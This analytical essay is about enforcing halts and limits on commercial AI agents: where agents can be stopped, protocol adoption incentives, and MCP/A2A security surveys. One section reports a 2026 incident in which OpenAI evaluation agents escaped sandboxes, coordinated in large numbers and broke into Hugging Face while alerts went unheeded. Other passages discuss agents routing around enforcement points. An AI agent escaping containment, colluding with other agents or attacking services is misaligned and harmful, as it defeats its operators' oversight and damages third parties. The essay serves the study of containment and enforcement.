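The split between authority and technology is much less reliable. It has no agreement rate, because Perez recorded it only after resolving the disagreements. It also depends heavily on one rule, which classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that no filter can reliably catch deepfakes would class many of them as missing technology. Reclassifying 191 of the 506 incidents would reverse the majority, and informational harms alone account for 236.

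### Six places to halt an agent

An enforcement point can also work perfectly and still leave most of the activity running. Perez lists six sites where someone could halt an agent.

| Site | What a halt there can leave behind | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Instructions it has already issued | The model's provider |
| The connections to tools and services | The agent's program, which may retry or find another route | The company using the agent |
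| The server running the agent's program | The model, and any copy of the program started elsewhere | That company or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | The agent's program and the tool calls it has already made | The model's provider |
| The processors | Chips the operator already has, since export controls cover buying them and not using them | The chip maker or a regulator |
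| The power supply | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere, and possibly damaged logs | The utility or data centre |

The first four sites are separate because an agent's program and its model usually run on different companies' computers. Suppose the marketplace's program has just received an instruction from the model to pay the seller. If the model's provider cuts the marketplace off a second later, the program can still make the payment. If the hosting company shuts down the program instead, the model keeps serving its other users, including a second copy of the program on another server. In both cases, the courier's agent continues with any order it has already accepted.

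None of the six halts reverses a payment, so Zhu and Wang wanted to block an order where it would take effect. The list is also incomplete. Perez adds that an incident in July 2026 revealed another site, the channel a group of agents used to communicate with each other.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In that incident, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes with some of its usual safeguards switched off, and the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

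This should have been an easy case for enforcement, because OpenAI controlled the models, the agents' programs and the computers they ran on. It didn't need anyone's permission to stop them. OpenAI's technical report gives the following dates:

- *27 June.* A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the evaluation, but the on-call responders advise that they don't need to stop it.
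- *5 July.* After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline. It resumes the evaluations two days later.
- *8 July.* Agents reach the public internet.
- *11 to 13 July.* Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems.
- *16 July.* Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown intruder.
- *20 July.* OpenAI links the attack to its own agents and stops the evaluation.
- *25 July.* OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved.

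Passage failed because the agents found a way around the boundary. Recognition failed less completely, since the monitoring detected unusual activity two weeks before the break-in, but the people who saw the alert didn't understand how serious it was. Nobody decided to end the evaluation on 27 June, so even a perfect mechanism for ending it would have made no difference that day.

Hugging Face's defences did better with less information. Its security team detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and Hugging Face had replaced two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI got in touch. This is good evidence that a target can defend itself without any cooperation from the agents or their operator. The success was only partial, though, because the agents had already run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and copied four private code repositories.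 Hugging Face also may not deserve all the credit for ending the attack, because Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't determine.

OpenAI argues that its customer products have protections that the test lacked. In a later experiment, it found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. If that holds up, it complicates the contrast between signals and infrastructure, because written instructions are closer to a signal and may have prevented some of what the sandbox failed to prevent. OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. OpenAI was also testing its own products, and nobody outside the company has checked the result as part of the investigation. Greenblatt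 (2026), a shorter post with the same title, explains that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

OpenAI's main lesson for security is that each goal needs several overlapping controls that don't depend on each other. Suppose two controls each stop 99 percent of escape attempts. If they fail independently, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both, but if they share a weak component, it could be as many as one in 100. Even the better figure is less comforting when there are many agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and with 10,000 independent attempts the chance that at least one succeeds is

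$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

Agents that share what they learn will probably do better than this. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The outlook is better for ordinary purchases, because a shopping agent usually has no reason to attack the bank. But it becomes less safe to assume that an enforcement point is outside an agent's control as agents become more capable.

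### Source-address filtering

Infrastructure can also fail because its operators don't switch it on. A well-documented example on the internet involves the source address, which is meant to show where a packet came from but is filled in by the sender, who can forge it. An attacker can send small requests to many servers with the victim's address as the source, and the servers will send their much larger replies to the victim.

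In *Network Ingress Filtering* (BCP 38, 2000), Paul Ferguson and Daniel Senie described a simple remedy for forged source addresses. An internet provider knows which addresses it has assigned to each customer, so it can discard any packet from that customer with a different source address. The infrastructure then checks a provenance field that anyone could otherwise forge.

Three of the four conditions hold reasonably well. The customer's packets have to pass through the provider, and the provider's contract allows it to filter them. Forged source addresses are mostly easy to recognize, though a customer with two providers may legitimately send packets through one provider using an address assigned by the other.

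The difficulty is that providers have little motive to filter. A provider pays for the filter and deals with complaints when the filter discards a legitimate packet, while most of the benefit goes to victims on other networks. If filtering costs a provider 1,000 euros a year, saves it 100 euros and saves others 50,000, it is worth doing overall, but a provider that considers only its own finances won't do it.

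Nearly two decades later, many networks still had no such filter. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie et al., 2019) analysed tests in which volunteers' computers tried to send packets with forged addresses. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks tested let such packets out. The volunteers weren't a random sample, so the share for the whole internet could differ, and it may have changed since.

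The study also suggests that incentives aren't the whole explanation. At least two thirds of the networks failed to block incoming packets with source addresses forged to look internal. The filter that blocks these packets protects the network that installs it, yet it was missing more often. Some operators probably don't know about the problem or never get around to fixing it, like the careless developers who leave out a halt function.

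If three quarters of networks filter, attacks may fall by much less than three quarters, because an attacker can move to a network that doesn't. The buyer's card limit, by contrast, protects her even if no other bank offers one, and the bank that runs it is working for her. A hosting company asked to stop a marketplace's agent on her behalf is in much the same position as the internet provider, because it would bear the cost and she would get the benefit.

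### Agents outside any gateway

Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. The computer's owner then controls the first four of the six sites and has already bought the processors. There is no model provider to cut off access and no gateway in front of the model. Anthropic could withdraw Fable and Mythos in June because they ran on servers it controlled, but a developer who has published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

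Authorities could try to act earlier, at the websites that distribute models. None of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed addresses these websites, and taking a model down wouldn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Courts and regulators can order a company to delete a model, as the US Federal Trade Commission did with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained a face-recognition model on its users' pictures without proper consent. But weights are easy to copy, and the order relied on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had complied.

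Supporters of infrastructure reply that a privately run agent can do little to other people until it touches somebody else's service, and that service can then enforce the rules. The agent still needs a bank to move money and a marketplace to buy a bicycle. Hugging Face's response supports this argument, since it didn't matter to its defenders who was running the model. Services also have a better incentive to act than networks do with source-address filtering, because a service that blocks an attacker protects itself.

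This reply is right about many of the worst cases, such as theft and break-ins, but it leaves gaps. A service may gain from the harmful action, as the marketplace does when an agent buys something its owner had cancelled. The harm may also be too spread out for any one service to notice. If an agent places one fraudulent order at each of 100 marketplaces, each sees a single new customer. And most online shops don't have a security team like Hugging Face's.

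A service may also lack the authority to keep an agent out. Perez expects disputes about this to start from older American cases on automated visitors, which reached different results. In 2000, eBay won an injunction against a crawler that had got past its technical blocks. In 2003, California's Supreme Court held that trespass, the legal theory behind eBay's injunction, didn't cover electronic messages that neither damaged a computer nor impaired its operation. When LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that collected data from its site, hiQ obtained an injunction against the block. LinkedIn won in 2022, more than five years after the dispute began, through its user agreement and a settlement. A marketplace that wants to keep agents out would therefore do well to prohibit them in its terms, as Amazon has.

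### Rehearsing a stop across several companies

A rehearsal could show how much infrastructure can enforce in a chain like the buyer's. The marketplace, the courier, a bank and the companies that supply their models and hosting would build a closed copy of their systems that uses play money. Testers would give the agents tasks that the agents could finish only by exceeding a limit or ignoring a cancellation. The testers would then try to stop a third of the runs with a halt signal, a third with infrastructure, and a third with both.

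For each run, the testers would record how long the stop took, what the agents did after the stop order, and which of the four conditions failed first. They would also run ordinary orders to see how many the controls blocked by mistake. If infrastructure stopped 300 runs out of 300, the true failure rate would probably be below 1 percent for agents like those in the test. The testers should then repeat the exercise with many agents that can share information, because thousands of agents might find a gap that one agent missed.

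If infrastructure alone stopped nearly everything and blocked few ordinary orders, its supporters would be right about chains in which every company cooperates. If most failures came from a lack of motive or authority, new technology would help less than liability or a clear legal power to order a stop. If the agents mostly went around the enforcement points, neither the technology nor the legal measures would help until somebody closed those routes.

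Banks and hosting companies could also improve the record of real incidents by publishing how many agent actions they block, since Perez's data lack these successes. Human coders could classify a random 250 of the 632 incidents without a stop in place, enough to estimate the share that lacked authority to within about six percentage points. When containment fails, outside investigators need more access than they had at OpenAI. METR, whose staff took part in that investigation, wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. To judge the enforcement as well as the agents, investigators would also need the security alerts and a record of who decided how to respond to them.

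For privately run agents, the testers could have unidentified agents attempt harmless versions of fraud on a random sample of consenting services, large and small. If the small services caught nearly as many attempts as the large ones, the service would be a good enough enforcement point. If the small services caught few, attackers could target them instead, and the buyer would be safest at a marketplace that somebody had tested.

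## Whether mandatory features survive adoption pressure

A marketplace that doesn't want to pay to build a halt function can look for a protocol that doesn't require one. MCP and A2A are open, so anyone may publish a version without that requirement. Suppose one protocol takes three weeks to implement because it requires signed halts and spending caps, and a rival takes an afternoon. Many developers will choose the rival. Once most shopping agents use it, a marketplace that supports only the stricter protocol has few customers, and the strict rules protect hardly anyone.

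The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made tool annotations optional to keep the barrier to entry low. The first version of MCP, in November 2024, also did not require authentication for remote servers, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth, a common standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account held with another.

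### Why some protocols spread

In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) used case studies to explain why some internet protocols spread and others, including some technically better ones, did not. They conclude that what matters most at the start is that the protocol fills a real need and that early adopters gain something before the rest of the internet supports it. Protocols that help when only one end changes do better than those that need both ends to change. Protocols also succeed most easily when the people who do the work are the ones who benefit.

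A halt field scores badly here because it needs code at both ends, and the marketplace pays for a function that mostly benefits the buyer. The buyer's prepaid card scores well because it limits her losses from the first day, whatever the marketplace does.

Thaler and Aboba list protection against threats among the factors that affect whether a protocol later outgrows its original purpose, not among those that decide its early success. WEP, an early encryption method for Wi-Fi, and the first version of SSH both spread widely despite their flaws. A protocol can therefore be widely adopted without safety fields and add them later if its design allows extensions, but a later revision doesn't repair the software people are already running.

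Thaler and Aboba list mandates among several ways to get a protocol started. A government can require a particular encryption method, or pay companies to adopt a new standard, as Japan did for IPv6. They think these strategies often work but don't guarantee success, and they advise waiting five to ten years before calling a protocol a failure. MCP dates from 2024 and A2A from 2025, so older protocols are better evidence of what happens to a mandatory feature.

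### A model of adoption and refusal

Let *V* be the value of a marketplace's trade with agents, *c* the cost of supporting a safety field, and *q* the share of that trade that comes from buyers who refuse to deal without the field. The marketplace adopts the field when

$$qV > c$$

With trade worth 100 and a cost of 10, it adopts once refusing buyers account for just over 10 percent of its trade.

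Each buyer also weighs *b*, the business she loses by refusing a marketplace that lacks the field, against *h*, the harm she expects to avoid. She refuses when *h* is greater than *b*. If *b* is 5 and *h* is 2, she doesn't refuse, and neither does anyone else in her position. Then *q* stays at zero and no marketplace adopts the field. Internet providers that skip source-address filtering are in a similar situation to these marketplaces, because other networks rarely refuse their traffic.

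The stalemate can break, because refusing gets cheaper as adoption grows. Suppose a share *x* of marketplaces have the field, and a buyer who turns one marketplace down has a chance *x* of finding an equally good bicycle at one of them. Her average loss is then *b*(1 − *x*), and she refuses when

$$h > b(1-x), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad x > 1-\frac{h}{b}$$

With the same numbers, the threshold is 60 percent adoption. A marketplace loses nothing by dropping the field until adoption passes that level. Buyers then gain by refusing marketplaces that lack the field, so the remaining marketplaces have to adopt it. A mandate might therefore only need to raise adoption above 60 percent, after which buyers would sustain it themselves.

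Real buyers differ, which can lower the threshold substantially. If buyers with 12 percent of the trade order expensive goods and expect to avoid harm of 20, they will refuse from the start, which is enough to make every marketplace in the example adopt.

A gatekeeper can refuse at less cost than a single buyer can. For example, a payment network that handles 30 percent of the trade can announce a rule in advance. A marketplace that ignored the rule would lose 30 to save 10, so most comply, and the network loses very little business by insisting.

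### IPsec and HTTP/2

IPsec encrypts and authenticates packets. When engineers designed IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, in the 1990s, they required every full implementation to include IPsec. RFC 4294, the April 2006 list of requirements for IPv6 devices, kept it as a MUST. RFC 6434 replaced that list in December 2011 and lowered the requirement to a SHOULD.

The old rule required software to include IPsec but didn't require anyone to use it. Two computers need shared keys before IPsec can protect anything. RFC 4294 required support for keys entered by hand, but only recommended the automatic key management that would have made IPsec useful between computers with no prior arrangement. In the model, *q* was close to zero, because IPv6 devices didn't generally reject each other for lacking IPsec. Using IPsec also had drawbacks, and Thaler and Aboba mention that it interferes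 with a method network operators use to inspect traffic.

Adoption pressure doesn't fully explain the retreat. By 2011, applications had other ways to encrypt their traffic, such as TLS, which protects web pages. RFC 6434 also accepts that implementing all of IPsec may not be worthwhile on a small sensor. IPsec has done well in private networks, where one organisation controls both ends.

The working group for HTTP/2, a faster version of the protocol that carries web pages, couldn't agree to require encryption, so the standard, RFC 7540 of May 2015, permits unencrypted connections. The major browsers nevertheless support HTTP/2 only over encrypted ones, so a website that wanted the extra speed for its visitors had to set up encryption.

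This refusal did the browser makers almost no harm. Sites without encryption still loaded over the older HTTP/1.1, so users had no reason to switch browsers. Encryption also became cheaper for websites, because the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates at the end of 2015. Statistics from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, show encrypted page loads rising from 46 to 67 percent during 2017. HTTP/2 doesn't explain all of that rise, since browsers had also begun to warn users about some unencrypted pages.

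Developers of shopping agents could copy the browsers. An agent could still order from a marketplace that has no halt function but ask the buyer to confirm each step, and offer quick purchases only on marketplaces that have one. The buyer loses less by going without a convenience than by giving up the bicycle, so *b* may fall below *h*.

### The 2024 rules for bulk email

In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced new rules for companies that send email in bulk, and the first of them took effect in February 2024. Google's strictest rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders have to do the following:

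- publish a list of the servers that may send mail for their domain (SPF)
- sign their messages cryptographically (DKIM)
- publish a policy on what receivers should do with mail that fails these checks (DMARC)
- let people unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click

All four were existing standards that senders had been free to ignore. Google first returned temporary errors for a small share of the noncompliant mail, then started rejecting some of it in April 2024. It later reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65 percent.

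Google and Yahoo could make *q* large by themselves. A shop that can't reach Gmail users loses a big part of its audience, while compliance mostly means changing some settings. However, the reported effect is Google's assessment of its own policy, and it doesn't measure how much spam disappeared, because a spammer can authenticate mail from a domain he owns.

Google also tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3 percent, a rule that is harder to satisfy with a field alone. A payment network could set a similar limit on charges that customers dispute because they had already sent a halt. The network would need proof from customers that they sent the halts in time, but it wouldn't need to inspect the marketplace's agent.

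### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Two privacy signals come close to a natural experiment, because their technical designs are nearly identical and their legal consequences are not. Each is one line that a browser adds to its requests:

```
DNT: 1
Sec-GPC: 1
```

The first is Do Not Track, which Firefox introduced in 2011. Obeying it could cost a website advertising income, and visitors couldn't easily tell whether a site obeyed. In 2012, Microsoft switched the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, and advertisers objected that it no longer expressed the user's choice. Yahoo stopped honouring it in 2014. From that year, Californian law required websites to disclose how they responded to such signals, but a site could comply by stating that it ignored them. The World Wide Web Consortium closed its working group in January 2019 after too few companies had deployed the standard,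 and Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in 2025.

Global Privacy Control, introduced in October 2020, is a signal that visitors can send to websites to opt out of the sale or sharing of their personal information. California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to honor it. In August 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had failed to process these signals. In September 2025, California's privacy agency fined the farm-store chain Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for the same failure. From January 2027, browser makers will also have to offer Californians an opt-out signal.

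In the model, the expected penalty replaces *qV*. No visitor has to boycott a shop, and a regulator can find violations fairly easily by sending the signal and watching which trackers load. But Global Privacy Control is also a narrower request than Do Not Track was, since a site can obey it and still record what visitors do for its own purposes. The two penalties show that sites can now be penalized for ignoring the signal, which was never the case for Do Not Track, but they don't show that most websites obey it.

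### MCP authorization and signed A2A cards in 2026

Zhou and colleagues looked for public MCP servers through two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent each candidate an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Of these, 40.55 percent offered their tools without authentication, 30.45 percent used OAuth, and 29 percent used a fixed token or key.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports a much worse figure. He combined eleven sources, including software directories and records of website certificates, confirmed 640 servers in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. Of those, 91.8 percent lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55 percent, which includes servers with a fixed key because they also lack OAuth. The remaining gap probably comes from differences between the samples, neither of which is random.

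MCP permits open servers, and many have little to protect. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

For A2A, nobody appears to have published a sound count of signed agent cards. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports 310 valid cards from a probe of 36.1 million registered domains. It doesn't report how many are signed, though the data already collected could be used to count them. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reports a check of 22,341 hosts from a catalogue of API providers, in which 65 providers had a card. It doesn't discuss signatures. *Every A2A agent card now has a free trust report page* (Pico) claims that almost none of the 50 cards in one directory have "signed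 capabilities", but this is weak evidence because the post promotes a service that grades agent cards.

The count of 310 leaves out agents inside company networks and probably misses many on subdomains. Even so, public A2A agents are rare, and large websites have barely begun to describe their MCP servers. *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (webhosting.today, 2026) reports that, in a scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, fewer than 15 sites had either an MCP server card (a file that describes an MCP server) or a catalogue of their programming interfaces. In the same scan, 78 percent had a robots.txt file.

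A2A's maintainers could therefore make signatures compulsory now and break very few existing cards, though the extra work might put off developers who haven't started yet. If the maintainers wait until A2A is popular, they will face the problem MCP has now, where somebody would have to change thousands of servers.

### Who refuses non-compliant agents

No large client, registry or cloud service appears to reject agents because their cards are unsigned or because they can't be halted. The closest equivalent is the review Anthropic and OpenAI carry out before listing an MCP server in their directories. Both companies require developers to label what their tools do and can reject a submission that lacks these labels. Users can still connect to an unlisted server.

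Amazon's AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, includes a registry with access rules and logs. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) reports that the registry doesn't verify agents' capabilities. Letting developers add a feature also doesn't give them a reason to build it. A2A lets anybody define an extension, but the paper reports that more than six months after A2A's release, nobody had proposed one for governance functions such as voting, audit and passing a decision to a human.

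Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 agents in their index, ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests. A shop that required signatures would have turned away the other 29 and lost any business they brought.

Some merchants instead refuse agents that identify themselves. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports on visits to 555 merchants' sites by a simple bot and an automated browser, both of which announced what they were. At 105 sites, or 18.9 percent, neither could read the home page. The share was 43 percent among the 35 travel sites. The study didn't test disguised agents, so it doesn't show whether hiding would have helped. The merchants were clients of two payment processors, not a random sample.

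If disguise does help, agents have an incentive not to identify themselves. Suppose an agent's trade is worth 100, identifying itself costs 10, and sites with 19 percent of its trade turn it away if it does. Identification then costs 29 in total, so it pays only if the sites that require it account for more than 29 percent of the agent's trade.

A peer could also judge an agent by the content of its card, but it would make mistakes. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had nine language models assess the 310 cards they found, 28 of which two people had already labelled suspicious or malicious. GPT-5.5, which agreed most closely with the human labels, caught 25 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 harmless cards. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half of the harmless ones. A client that refused every flagged agent would lose honest partners, which would raise *b*.

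### Empty compliance

A mandate can also fail after everybody has adopted the field, if nothing acts on it. Thaler and Aboba list three signs of a failed protocol: no mainstream software includes it, nobody switches it on, or nobody has an application for it. A field sent in every message can seem to show none of these signs and still have no effect.

A directory that requires tool annotations gets them from developers, but most clients do little with them. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers wrote that no client let users filter tools by annotation or displayed annotations in approval prompts. The nearest equivalent they knew of was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17 percent of the server's users had enabled. They think this is partly because people who build autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to sandbox the agent, while companies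 want more labels than exist.

The email rules have a similar gap. Google requires a DMARC policy but accepts this one:

```
v=DMARC1; p=none
```

With the second part, a domain's owner asks receivers to take no special action when a message fails the checks. The owner can still request reports on who sends mail in the domain's name and adopt a stricter policy later. But a sender that never adopts one has still met the requirement without asking anyone to block forgeries.

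Sometimes the receiver does act on the field, but the mechanism behind it is faulty. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 MCP servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The sample isn't typical of all servers with OAuth, because it included only those that let new clients register automatically and that outsiders could test. Anyone who checked only whether a server had a login would have counted all 119 as secure. Rules similarly fall short of their purpose when phone companies sign spoofed calls or an official MCP kit skips a compulsory output check.

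Errors in a field can be a sign that nobody reads it. Of the 65 providers in Lane's survey, 12 list their agent's skills in the wrong format, and one card has no name. A client that depended on those cards would presumably have failed, and somebody would have complained. Lane blames the errors on the lack of a tool that tells publishers whether their card works. His finding that only ten cards pass every check is less certain. He marks cards down for using `supportedInterfaces`, a field that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list as compulsory in version 1.0, so his checker may have wrongly failed some cards.

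The adoption model shows how much checking it takes to prevent empty compliance. Suppose a working halt function costs 10 and merely writing `"haltable": true` costs 1. Let *d* be the chance that refusing buyers discover that the field is empty and take their business elsewhere. Building the real function is cheaper when

$$10 < 1 + d\,qV, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d > \frac{9}{qV}$$

If buyers with 20 percent of the trade insist on halts, *qV* is 20 and *d* has to exceed 45 percent. If all buyers insist, *d* only has to exceed 9 percent. More refusals make each check more effective, but they don't help at all if *d* is zero.

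### How to tell whether a mandate changed behaviour

Suppose a payment network requires marketplaces with more than 5,000 agent orders a month to honour halts. The share that send `haltable` will almost certainly rise. Researchers should record that share, but they should also place unannounced orders, halt them, and check the bank statements for charges. If the share sending the field rises from 30 to 95 percent while the share that actually stop orders rises from 25 to 28 percent, the rule has mostly led marketplaces to send the field without honouring halts.

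The researchers also need to know what would have happened without the rule. They could test marketplaces just above and just below the limit, before the announcement and again a year later. If the share with a working halt rises from 25 to 60 percent in the group above the limit and from 25 to 30 percent in the group below it, the rule probably accounts for about 30 points of the 35-point rise. With 200 marketplaces in each group, the margin of error on that estimate is roughly 13 points either way. A marketplace could split its business to stay under the limit, so the researchers should assign the groups using order counts from before the announcement.

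Disappearing endpoints could distort the result. Padilla found that 41.6 percent of the MCP servers he had confirmed in one round were gone three days later. If careless marketplaces close or stop accepting agents, the average improves even though the remaining marketplaces haven't changed. The researchers should follow the original marketplaces by name and find out where the missing ones went. If many moved to a protocol without halts, the mandate drove business away from the network and left those marketplaces' customers no better protected.

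A final test would show whether the rule is still needed. Once most marketplaces honour halts, the network could stop enforcing the rule for a random tenth of them, tell them so, and test them again after a year. If they still stop when asked, buyers' own refusals are probably enough to keep marketplaces honouring halts. Otherwise, the network will have to keep enforcing the rule.
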